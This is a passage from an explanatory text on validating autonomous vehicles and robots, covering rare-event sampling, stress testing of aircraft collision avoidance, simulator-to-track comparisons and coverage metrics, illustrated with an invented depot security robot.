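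In driving, importance sampling is much harder to apply to traffic than to weather. A test may involve eight other cars that each choose a manoeuvre ten times a second, and almost all of these choices are harmless. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that the importance weights can then vary so much that the method becomes very inefficient, which is why many methods handle only short stretches of road with few other vehicles.

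Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method to longer drives. They trained a neural network to control the surrounding cars by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The network learned which car should make a dangerous move, when, and with what probability. Its reward increased with the precision of the resulting crash rate estimate.

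Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at such tasks because only a few moments among millions are informative. The researchers therefore deleted from the training data every moment when a crash was not possible in the near term, and joined the rest. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

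The following table shows how many tests it took to know the crash rate to within about 30 percent, first with ordinary traffic and then with the trained traffic:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
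| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The track figures for ordinary traffic must have been calculated, since nobody drove a real car through 25 million tests. The simulated highway provides a better check because the researchers ran tests there with both trained and ordinary traffic. On the 400-metre stretch, the car crashed about once in 310 tests with trained traffic and once in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic, so crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the shares of different crash types.

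The researchers call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result in ordinary simulated traffic. If this simulated traffic differs from real traffic, the weights do not correct the difference. The study varied only the road layout and the moving vehicles, not the weather. In Michigan Engineering (2023), Feng hopes that the method will help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. That would first require enough data on ordinary operation to know p, and such data is easier to collect for highway traffic than for surgery.

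*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses another weakness, which is that the tests become less efficient if the real car behaves differently from the model used to prepare the test traffic. It adjusts the traffic during testing. The method still needs a known p, however, and while the depot's owner can look up how often fog occurs, he or she has no such table for where the next thief will climb.

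### Searching for failures

Developers often want to find a failure and fix it long before they want to know how often it happens. Search-based testing uses the result of each test to choose the next ones. It needs a fitness function, which scores each test by how close the system came to failing.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They scored each test by taking the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian and subtracting 2.5 metres. A negative score means the car came too close. A score of 0.3 means a near miss, which a pass-or-fail result would record only as a pass.

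At the depot, the fitness of a test could be the number of seconds from the intruder's landing to the correct alarm, with more than ten seconds counting as a failure. For the dusk scenario, the algorithm starts with, say, 20 random combinations of rain, distance and time to reach cover. Perhaps all 20 pass, but the alarm takes eight seconds in heavy rain at 120 metres. The algorithm keeps the five slowest tests, mixes and slightly changes their values to create 20 new tests, and runs those. After ten rounds, it may have found several intrusions that the robot reports too late.

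The German research institute fortiss offers OpenSBT, an open-source framework for this kind of testing that was built for automated driving. Users can swap the simulator, the fitness function and the search algorithm. In the institute's white paper *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) list simulation-based testing among the civilian methods that could be useful to armed forces, but say that researchers must still redirect such methods towards adversarial conditions.

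Search works well only if the score gets worse as the tests get closer to a failure. If fog, darkness and stacks each delay the robot's alarm by a second or two, the algorithm can follow the delays to the one combination where the robot fails. But if the robot never responds in that combination and responds in two seconds in all the others, the algorithm has no trend to follow and does no better than trying combinations in random order, which takes about 650 tests on average.

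A search doesn't measure how often the system fails, even when it finds failures, because the algorithm is designed to return to areas where it has already found them. Finding no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe either. Formal verification can in principle prove that no failure exists by exhaustively checking a mathematical model of the system, but for large systems this usually requires simplifying the model or checking only parts of it.

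### Finding the likeliest failure

A search can easily return failures that will never happen in practice. Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by looking for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes applying it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X was then being developed to replace an older system, TCAS.

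The method treats a simulation as a series of steps. At each step t, the algorithm chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and a model supplies its probability in the current situation sₜ. The aim is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …, on condition that the last situation is a failure.

A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the most probable failure using three kinds of reward. It receives a fixed bonus for reaching a failure. If the simulation ends without one, it receives a penalty based on how far away the failure was, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft. At each earlier step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure has the highest total reward if the bonus is large enough.

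For the depot, suppose an intruder gets through unreported if he lands while the camera faces away (probability 0.1) and then crouches at once (0.2). He also gets through if the lamp fails just as he lands (0.0001). The log-probability is −2.3 − 1.6 = −3.9 for the crouching intruder and −9.2 for the lamp failure, so the algorithm reports the crouching intruder as the more likely failure.

The researchers received the prototypes as finished programs and could not see or set their internal state, so they had the algorithm choose the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates all its random events. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the algorithm can return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. It builds a tree of seed sequences, returning more often to promising branches and occasionally trying neglected ones.

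Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They started from 100 encounters between two aircraft, simulated up to 2,000 flights for each, and found near collisions in 18 of the encounters. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo sampling found none.

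The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so the 18 percent isn't a collision rate. They also quote separate simulations of almost six million encounters drawn from a statistical model of American airspace, in which the probability of a near collision was about 1.7 in 10,000 with a later version of ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. The search helps explain how the rare cases happen. In some three-aircraft encounters, for example, all three pilots received the same instruction because the aircraft coordinated only in pairs and the messages conflicted. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

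Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators in parallel to look for encounters that one system handled and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flights in which only ACAS X had a near collision, and 39 in which only TCAS had one. Some of these flights share a starting position, so it is better to count positions, which gives 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X did better on both counts, as it did in the large random simulations. When new software arrives at the depot, its owner could use the same approach to search for intruders whom the old version reported and the new one misses.

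The most likely failure is only as realistic as the probabilities in the model. In these simulations, pilots always obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. They also received none of the earlier traffic alerts that real pilots get, so some sudden manoeuvres appeared more common in the model than they are in reality.

ACAS X became the accepted successor to TCAS in September 2018, and adaptive stress testing has since spread to other systems. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the method in a general form, with the aircraft problem as one of several examples. Users must define the failure, the simulator and the probabilities for each new application.

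### Cars that cause crashes on purpose

Researchers often call the other cars in such tests "adversarial". In the simpler task of Feng and colleagues, a single neural network controlled all of these cars and received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. None of the drivers had a destination or anything to gain, although some of their behaviour looked like teamwork. In one crash, a car cut in from the front right, another changed lanes from the rear left, and a third accelerated from the rear right, together boxing in the car under test.

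This is worst-case search, in which an algorithm varies a scenario to find failures but no opponent has goals of its own. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes dense reinforcement learning, together with scenario search, as a way to expose failures. That description fits the simpler task of finding failures. In the main experiment, the same technique estimated a crash rate, so a reader cannot tell from an algorithm's name whether its output is a list of failures or a rate.

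Worst-case search needs limits on what the other cars may do. An oncoming car can always swerve into the automated car's lane too late for any automated car to avoid it. Lee and colleagues point out that in many applications some kind of failure is almost always reachable. Without limits, the search would return thousands of these unavoidable crashes, and developers would find nothing to fix. The careful-driver benchmark in ISO 34502 also excludes such crashes.

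Importance sampling is another reason. A manoeuvre that human drivers never make has zero probability under p, so its weight is zero and any crash it causes adds nothing to the estimate. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, all cars therefore drove normally except for selected ones at selected moments.

Only some of these limits make sense for the depot's intruders. A simulated climber should not jump a three-metre fence, because no real climber could. But the tests should include crawling even if few past intruders crawled, since a thief may choose to crawl because he expects the robot to miss him.

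### Finding the edge of good performance

Developers may also want to know where the system starts to fail. Suppose the robot reports a person in heavy rain from 20 metres away but not from 150. The owner tests 85 metres next, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Eight such tests locate the change to within about half a metre, while testing every half metre would take about 260. This assumes the result changes only once between 20 and 150 metres.

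With several parameters, the edge becomes a surface, and halving is no longer enough. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, described in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins et al., 2018), was built for this problem. Despite its name, it too does worst-case search. It fits a statistical model to the tests run so far to predict the results in between, and chooses the next tests where the predicted result changes sharply or the prediction is uncertain. It then groups the finished tests by how the vehicle behaved and picks out neighbouring tests that fall into different groups.

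Pairs of nearly identical tests with different outcomes help engineers diagnose failures. If the robot reports a climber at 92 metres but misses him at 93, an engineer can compare the two recordings and look for what changed. The owner can also use the boundary between detection and failure to set an operating limit, such as a maximum distance between the robot and any part of the fence in heavy rain.

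Some of these edges are easy to miss. In the T-junction simulations of Arab and colleagues, the car could usually either stop or steer clear. An intermediate mode, in which it could only soften the impact, took up 1.9 percent of the feasible parameter space. Twenty tests drawn uniformly at random would miss a region of that size about two times in three.

Boundary search doesn't give a failure rate, because it is designed to place about as many tests on the failing side of the boundary as on the passing side. To obtain a rate, the owner would have to map the whole failing region and work out how often service conditions fall inside it.

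### Generative and language models

All of these methods vary a scenario that someone has already described, but generative models can supply new ones. Zhou and colleagues' survey describes how quickly this work has grown. Most of the 31 primary studies it examines in depth date from 2023 to 2025. Some of the models learn from recorded traffic and produce more traffic like it. TrafficGen (2023), for example, models how vehicles interact, while SEAL (2024) combines reinforcement learning with human driving skills to produce dangerous situations. Others generate matching video and laser-scanner data. Large language models turn a written description into a test file that a simulator can run.

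The depot's owner could ask a language model for fifty ways to get past a fence robot. The list might include crawling under a tarpaulin or sending a dog ahead, neither of which is among the domain's six factors. This would help at the functional scenario stage, but someone would still have to discard duplicates and define parameter ranges and an oracle for each remaining idea.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a scenario from a language model may read well and still contain a path that no vehicle could physically follow. They also treat several promising results as claims that need independent validation. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) takes a stricter approach. The tester writes down what must be true of the scenario, and a solver uses answer set programming, a method of solving logical rules, to look for arrangements that satisfy those conditions. The system also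 uses motion planning, which can work out drivable paths, and monitors the finished run. This approach is less inventive than a language model but easier to check. A language model could also propose scenarios for the solver to check, so that impossible ones are rejected.

The results of generated tests are difficult to turn into a failure rate. A language model does not provide a usable probability for each kind of intrusion it suggests, so the owner can't calculate the weights p/q. A model trained on recorded traffic could in principle stand in for p, but it would have to estimate rare events accurately, and data on those are scarcest, as seven of the studies in the survey point out.

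### Do simulated failures happen on the track?

A simulated failure may be caused by a flaw in the simulator. The Fremont study tested this with a 2018 Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California and simulated 1,294 versions of the hesitating pedestrian, varying when he started, how far he walked before stopping, and how long he stood still. About 2 percent of the simulations were unsafe, but that figure depends on the ranges the researchers chose and doesn't estimate how often real encounters with pedestrians would be unsafe.

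They then took seven versions to the real site, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian:

| Result in simulation | Versions | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with values close to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe neighbours | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, five were unsafe (62.5 percent), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the fifteen it predicted would be safe, fourteen were safe (93.3 percent). The simulator therefore pointed to real weaknesses, but the 62.5 percent figure is very imprecise. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent, and they were repeats of only two versions of the test. The car also ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, so the results do not describe current driving software.

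Individual track runs could differ greatly from the simulation and from each other. In one version, the simulated car kept at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 metres on its first run. In another, the smallest distance on the track ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs with the same settings.

To find out how much of this came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the values measured on the track. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between repeats came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They conclude that their simulator could identify tests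 worth running but could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

The recordings from the track also showed why the car failed. In the collision, it did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between yielding and driving on. That behaviour is a real defect, whatever the exact distances, and a developer can repair it. So a simulated failure is more convincing if the track reproduces its cause as well as its outcome.

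Such checks take a lot of labor. About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half day completing around 25 runs. The later track tests by Feng and colleagues avoided much of this work by surrounding a real car with virtual traffic. This setup tests the real car's steering and braking, and nobody gets hurt in a crash. But the car's sensors had no real vehicles to detect, and the researchers did not repeat their simulated crashes one by one on the track to see which ones also happened there. Their results therefore can't replace the comparison by Fremont and colleagues.

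Simulator errors matter more the harder an algorithm searches for failures. If the simulated fog hides people slightly too well, a random sample will contain a few false failures, but a search for the worst case will converge on them. Importance sampling has a similar problem because its formula corrects for how often the fog appears but not for errors in how it looks.

The depot's owner should therefore repeat some of the simulated intrusions in the real yard, choosing failures, clear passes, and tests near the boundary between them. Passes seem to need no repair, but they are included because the real robot may miss an intruder whom the simulated one reports, and that error will never appear on a list of simulated failures. A failure that exists only in simulation is less serious, since it just takes up some of the owner's time.

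## What does a coverage figure measure?

A coverage figure measures how much of a declared list the tests have exercised. It depends on the list as much as on the tests, so the same tests can score anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. The sixteen tests built earlier for the invented depot are an example. The table counts how many of the possible combinations they contain, starting with single values such as "fog", then pairs such as "fog and gravel", and so on up to all six factors:

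| Values combined | Possible combinations | In the sixteen tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 166 | 166 | 100% |
| 3 | 732 | 308 | 42% |
| 4 | 1,809 | 240 | 13% |
| 5 | 2,376 | 96 | 4% |
| 6 | 1,296 | 16 | 1.2% |

### Conditions and their combinations

The simplest criterion, ODD attribute coverage, counts single values of each factor. The depot has 20 such values, and four well-chosen tests can include them all because no factor has more than four. Those tests will expose a robot that never works in snow, though they may miss one that handles snow and grass separately but fails on snow-covered grass.

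t-way coverage divides the number of combinations of t values that appear in at least one test by the number that exist. One depot test contains 20 triples, since there are 20 ways to choose three factors out of six. Sixteen tests can therefore contain at most 16 × 20 = 320 of the 732 triples, or 44 percent. The depot's tests contain 308 because a few triples occur twice.

Suppose the robot can't see people among dense stacks when it is both dark and foggy. The sixteen tests include dense stacks in darkness (in clear weather), dense stacks in fog (at dusk), and two foggy nights, one with scattered pallets and one in an empty yard. The robot passes all sixteen tests, and the report correctly gives 100 percent pairwise coverage. Yet the robot fails in all 36 of the 1,296 combinations that include darkness, fog and dense stacks. A claim of "full combinatorial coverage" therefore means little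 without the value of t.

Raising t doesn't help with factors missing from the list, such as the intruder's posture, or with values as coarse as "rain".

### Situations and requirements

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage for autonomous robots in 2015. It measures what share of the kinds of situation defined by the testers the robot has faced in tests. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, explain that testers should be able to express such a measure as a percentage and that 100 percent should be achievable in practice. These conditions rule out kilometres driven, which have no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total number of failures.

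*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) applies situation coverage to a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It defines 12 ways the paths of the automated car and another car can cross, and eight environmental factors, such as fog density and road friction, with six steps each. That makes 12 + 48 = 60 values, but 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million, complete situations. The paper's program counts how often it has used each value and favours the ones it has used least. A hundred runs could easily include all 60 values and leave nearly all of the 20 million situations untested.

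In a coverage figure, a situation is the configuration before the run starts. Two runs that begin in the same way count as the same situation, however differently they develop. At a depot, for example, an intruder who walks straight to the warehouse and one who lies still for ten minutes would both count as "one person, dusk, east sector".

Requirement coverage is the share of written requirements that have at least one test, and capability coverage is the same share for the capabilities in the capability description. The depot's three tests, D-01 to D-03, cover two of its three capabilities, since none includes a fox. A single fox test would raise the figure from 67 to 100 percent but provide no evidence about foxes in any other weather. Counting pairings of capabilities and conditions is much stricter. The sixteen tests each exercise two capabilities, detecting the person and reporting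 the sector, so they cover 32 of the 3,024 pairings, or about 1 percent.

Teams can also count hazards. In the T-junction study described earlier, Arab and colleagues report covering 100 percent of hazards and unsafe control actions, against 1 percent or less for traditional methods. These percentages are out of the hazards and actions that their own analysis identified. The researchers write that engineers can't identify every hazardous state in advance and that some may remain unknown, so 100 percent here means that the tests covered every known hazard.

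### Recordings and traffic patterns

Developers who take scenarios from driving data want to know whether they have recorded enough. De Gelder and his co-authors, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose four formulas for this. The main one uses scenario categories C, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and tags L, such as "truck" or "rain", which testers derive from the ODD. If N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios of category C with tag L, then

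tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. The number n is how many examples of each pairing the developers want. The minimum prevents a thousand daytime cut-ins from making up for a lack of nighttime ones.

Suppose the depot has recorded staged intrusions of two categories, with light as the tag:

| | Daylight | Dusk | Darkness |
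|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing over | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Cutting through | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With n = 1, five of the six pairings count, which gives 83 percent. With n = 5, the same recordings give 5 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 17 out of 30, or 57 percent.

The other three formulas ask how much of the recording the categories describe. If M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at time t, and T is the number of recorded moments, then

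time coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × T)

Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario. A road user might count as relevant if they came within 50 metres of the car. A stricter version measures the share of each relevant road user's time nearby that they spent in a scenario, then averages those shares.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the formulas on HighD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways with more than 40,000 kilometres of driving, using ten categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 pairings occurred at least 12 times, so tag coverage is 100 percent for any n up to 12. Time coverage was only about 75 percent. The remaining moments fitted none of the ten categories, often because no other vehicle was near enough. The researchers note that adding a "no leading vehicle" category would bring time coverage to 100 percent.

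That improvement takes no additional driving. They point out that very broad categories have the same effect, since "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" describe every moment of any recording. False detections by the software also raise the figure, and missed scenarios lower it. Time coverage is therefore useful for finding stretches of data that nobody has described, but a high value doesn't show that the descriptions are good.

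The labels are a problem for other methods too. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against a list of 95 traffic conflicts from a large American study of everyday driving. People label a small number of video clips, and a large vision-language model learns from them and labels many more. A small model then learns to predict those labels from data the car's perception software has already computed. If one of the 95 conflicts never occurs in 10,000 clips, but the small model wrongly reports it in one clip per thousand, the conflict will seem to have occurred ten times and will count as covered.

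Schallau and Naujokat (2022), in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, assign recordings to classes with explicit logical rules, which are easier to check. For example, one rule is true when a pedestrian is in the car's lane less than ten metres ahead. The rules form a tree, every valid selection of branches is a scenario class, and coverage is the number of observed classes divided by the number the tree allows. Because long lists of missing classes are hard to interpret, Schallau and Naujokat also list pairs of features that never occur together, which amounts to pairwise coverage of the recordings.

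In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) count relationships between road users. They turn each traffic scene into a graph with a node for every road user and lines showing who is following, alongside or oncoming to whom. They search the graphs for 18 hand-made patterns, such as a vehicle with one car ahead and another in the next lane. Across 17,000 real scenes from American cities and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA, the patterns covered 62 percent of the nodes.

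Comparing the two sets is more informative than the 62 percent figure. One pattern, a leading vehicle that leaves its lane at an intersection, occurs in 8.2 percent of the real scenes but only 0.3 percent of the simulated ones, so testers using this simulation would rarely encounter it. The researchers also train a neural network to place similar scenes close together in an abstract space, where testers can look for regions that contain real scenes but no simulated ones. This method doesn't require hand-made patterns, but it makes the kinds of scenes missing from the simulation harder to describe.

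A graph could record whether a stack blocks the robot's view of the intruder, which the depot's six factors leave out. "Dense stacks" describes only the yard as a whole. In the graph, a line labelled "hides" would connect a stack to a person it blocks from view.

The criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | What testers count | Out of | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD attribute coverage | Values that appear in a test | All declared values | Faults that need two conditions together |
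| t-way coverage | Combinations of t values that appear in a test | All combinations of t declared values | Faults that need more than t conditions |
| Situation coverage | Kinds of situation that the tests have created | All defined kinds | What happens after the start, if only the start counts |
| Requirement or capability coverage | Requirements or capabilities with at least one test | All written ones | Unwritten ones, and conditions without a test |
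| Tag coverage of a database | Examples of each tag in each category, up to n | n × tags × categories | Events that nobody recorded or that software mislabelled |
| Time coverage of a database | Moments that belong to a scenario | All recorded moments | Important details hidden by broad categories |
| Graph-based coverage | Road users who form part of a known pattern | All road users in the scenes | Patterns that nobody defined |

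### The US Defense Department's guidebook

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". This spectrum includes all conditions and combinations of conditions in which the system should perform. Tests are adequate when they sample these conditions thoroughly. The guidebook's section on coverage gives no formula for a percentage and sets no target.

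It lists ten weather factors, including wind, humidity and the angle of the sun, followed by terrain, background clutter, friendly forces, and threats with their possible actions. Distances and timing add more. The total could easily reach "billions to trillions of combinations". This is plausible, since 20 factors with three values each already give 3.5 billion combinations, and 26 give 2.5 trillion. At that size, the share of all combinations tested is always practically zero. Covering every pair of values is still manageable, because 20 such factors have only 1,710 pairs, and a few dozen tests can contain them all.

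The Department of Defense gives two reasons why coverage is harder to achieve for autonomous systems than for traditional ones. First, an autonomous system must adjust to changing conditions without a human operator, so testers have to check whether it does. Second, machine-learning components may lack a physical model that predicts their output, which makes a test in one condition weaker evidence about similar conditions. An engineer who has tested a bridge with 10 and 20 tonnes can calculate what happens at 15, but a neural network that detects people at 50 and 100 metres may still miss one at 75.

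The guidebook also distinguishes this kind of coverage from code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. Code coverage can be especially misleading for the depot robot. Its detector is a neural network, which typically performs the same calculations on every image, so a test with a single walk past the fence in daylight might run every line of the detector's code.

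The Department recommends 15 methods for coverage problems, including simulation, hazard analysis and boundary testing. Adversarial testing is not among them, even though the list of factors includes adversaries' actions. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing for other problems, such as exploitable vulnerabilities.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

None of these criteria gives a failure rate. To estimate one, the depot's owner can draw intrusions at random from the operational profile and count the misses. As calculated earlier, the owner needs 299 straight passes to claim a miss rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A robot that misses 1 percent or more of intrusions has at most a one in twenty chance of passing all 299 tests. If the robot misses exactly one intruder, the same claim requires 473 tests in total.

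The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so running one simulated intrusion 299 times proves very little. It also assumes that test conditions occur as often as they do in service, that staged intruders are as hard to see as real ones, that the software does not change, and that the oracle recognises every miss. Finally, it assumes that real intruders keep to the profile, which they have no reason to do once they know where the robot is weak.

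Sixteen random passes would rule out only miss rates above 17 percent. The sixteen tests of the covering array don't support even that, because they aren't a random sample. A quarter of them take place in fog and a quarter in snow. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Two testers have the same coverage, since both test it on cats and dogs, but one uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7 percent.

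His remedy is to attach probabilities to the ODD itself. He uses an ontology to divide the domain into classes and assigns each class its probability of occurring in service. Testers can then sample from this model or use it to re-weight old results, much as in importance sampling. For the depot, a complete list would need 1,295 separate probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. Listing only how often each individual value occurs, such as rain or an empty yard, would need 14.

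Those 14 numbers would suffice if the factors were independent, but fog may be more common in the dark. Wiesbrock's method therefore lets the modeller express these dependencies as simple functions, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. He demonstrates it for automatic trains, with weather, track, signals and road crossings. As with any operational profile, the resulting failure rate is only as accurate as the probabilities someone has entered.

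Wiesbrock would keep dividing the domain until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. By that rule, "rain" must be split into at least two classes if the robot copes with drizzle but not with downpours. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but cites his own earlier experiments to argue that a rough model is still better than none.

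An average can also hide a high miss rate in one class. The robot in the importance-sampling example missed 30 percent of intruders in fog but 0.7 percent overall, so it meets a limit of 1 percent. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It could miss people with dark skin at twice that rate and still comply on average if it almost never missed people with light skin. He concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately. If the depot applied its limit separately to each of its four kinds of weather, it would need 4 × 299 = 1,196 passes without a miss.

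The 299-test rule is also hard on systems that are only slightly better than required. Although the foggy robot meets the overall limit, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing 299 random tests in a row. A plan that tolerates some misses treats it more fairly. Wiesbrock gives the standard formula for the number of tests:

n ≥ (a·√(p(1 − p)) + b·√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit and p is the rate the owner expects. The numbers a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on the risks the owner will tolerate. For a 20 percent risk of rejecting this robot, a is 0.84, and for a 5 percent risk of accepting one that misses 1 percent, b is 1.64. With p = 0.7 percent, the owner needs about 6,000 tests, twenty times 299.

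### Have the testers seen every kind of situation?

Even a long list of categories may leave some out. De Gelder and colleagues report that in 2019 Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how many types of scenario the testing has missed. The method uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets one must buy to get every card in a series.

If there are N equally common types, the average number of observations needed to see them all is

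N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For ten types this is about 29. For the depot's 1,296 combinations it would be about 10,000, nearly eight times the number of combinations, because the last few take so long to turn up.

Some scenario types are rarer than others in real traffic, and the rarest largely determines how long it takes to observe them all. In HighD, "merging into an occupied lane" accounts for 819 of about 237,000 scenarios, or one in 290. An observer would need almost 870 randomly drawn scenarios to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this type. In general, a type with probability p requires about 3/p scenarios for the same chance. The observer must therefore know how rare the rarest relevant type is, or choose a probability below which missing a type is acceptable. The observations must also be independent and come from the traffic in which the car will drive.

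A Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, doesn't require the number of types or their probabilities. It uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

If many combinations of conditions appear only once in a sample, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Suppose the depot's owner picks 400 random hours from last year's patrols and notes the light, weather, ground, clutter and fence sector for each. If 28 combinations occur exactly once, then about 28/400, or 7 percent, of patrol hours probably involve a combination that isn't in the sample. If the robot has passed tests in every combination in the sample, about 7 percent of its working time is still untested. The robot may perform well in those hours, so the 7 percent is not a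 failure rate.

This estimate assumes that the observations are independent and that conditions stay the same. Four hundred consecutive hours would give a misleading result because one foggy hour usually follows another. Driving data often has the same weakness. De Gelder and colleagues treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test, so one lane change can appear in the records of several vehicles.

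The estimate also works only if the observer can recognise something new. In HighD, the rarest of the ten categories has 819 examples and none has exactly one, so the formula gives a zero probability of a new category, even though a quarter of the recorded time fits none of the ten. The software could only sort scenes into categories it already had, so it could never report an eleventh. At the depot, a guard who watches the recordings and may write "other" could notice a crawling intruder as a new type, but software that only chooses among the 1,296 combinations could not.

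### Does higher coverage mean fewer undiscovered faults?

The depot example shows that deliberate coverage is far better than representative sampling at exposing faults that occur only in rare conditions. The sixteen tests include every pair of values, so they are certain to expose a robot that always fails on gravel in fog. Sixteen tests with values chosen uniformly at random would miss this fault about a quarter of the time. Sixteen tests that follow the operational profile, with fog one night in fifty and gravel in a third of cases, would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

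The covering array's advantage shrinks for faults that require more than two conditions. Sixteen random tests, with each value equally likely, contain about 261 triples on average, compared with 308 in the covering array. The random tests have a 36 percent chance of finding the fault that occurs in darkness, fog and dense stacks, which the covering array misses. The array's advantage depends on how many faults come from only one or two conditions, which a coverage figure doesn't measure.

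Experiments are a better test, provided that both sides run the same number of tests. Larger test suites usually have higher coverage and also find more failures, so comparing a large suite with a small one proves nothing about coverage. Tahir and Alexander made a fair comparison of this kind. They put three faults, one at a time, into the software of a simulated car and ran 100 tests with random situations and 100 that aimed for even coverage:

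| Fault in the car's software | Crashes, random | Crashes, coverage-based |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 | 30 |
| Reacts only if 95% sure that it sees a vehicle | 69 | 58 |
| Reacts only to vehicles in the exact centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Reacts only at very short range | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more crashes with every fault, although differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Both methods exposed all three faults, but this was not very demanding because each fault affects the car on every route through the junction. Aiming for coverage would probably help more with a fault that appears on only one of the 12 routes.

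Tahir and Alexander see the benefit of their method as letting them compare the crash rates of different routes, because it spread the runs fairly evenly, at about eight per route. Random selection tested some routes so rarely that their measured crash rate was 100 percent. Eight runs per route are still few, but the comparison is useful to a developer who wants to know where to start repairs.

Coverage can even fall as the tests get better. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared simulated pedestrians ranging from ones that move at random to ones that plan ahead. A test ended, and counted as interesting, when a pedestrian got in the car's way while the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians, the more capable ones produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage, because their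 tests ended sooner and passed through fewer situations. The study didn't consider whether the car then passed, so it doesn't show which pedestrians find more faults. But choosing pedestrians by situation coverage alone would have favoured the ones that produced fewer interesting tests.

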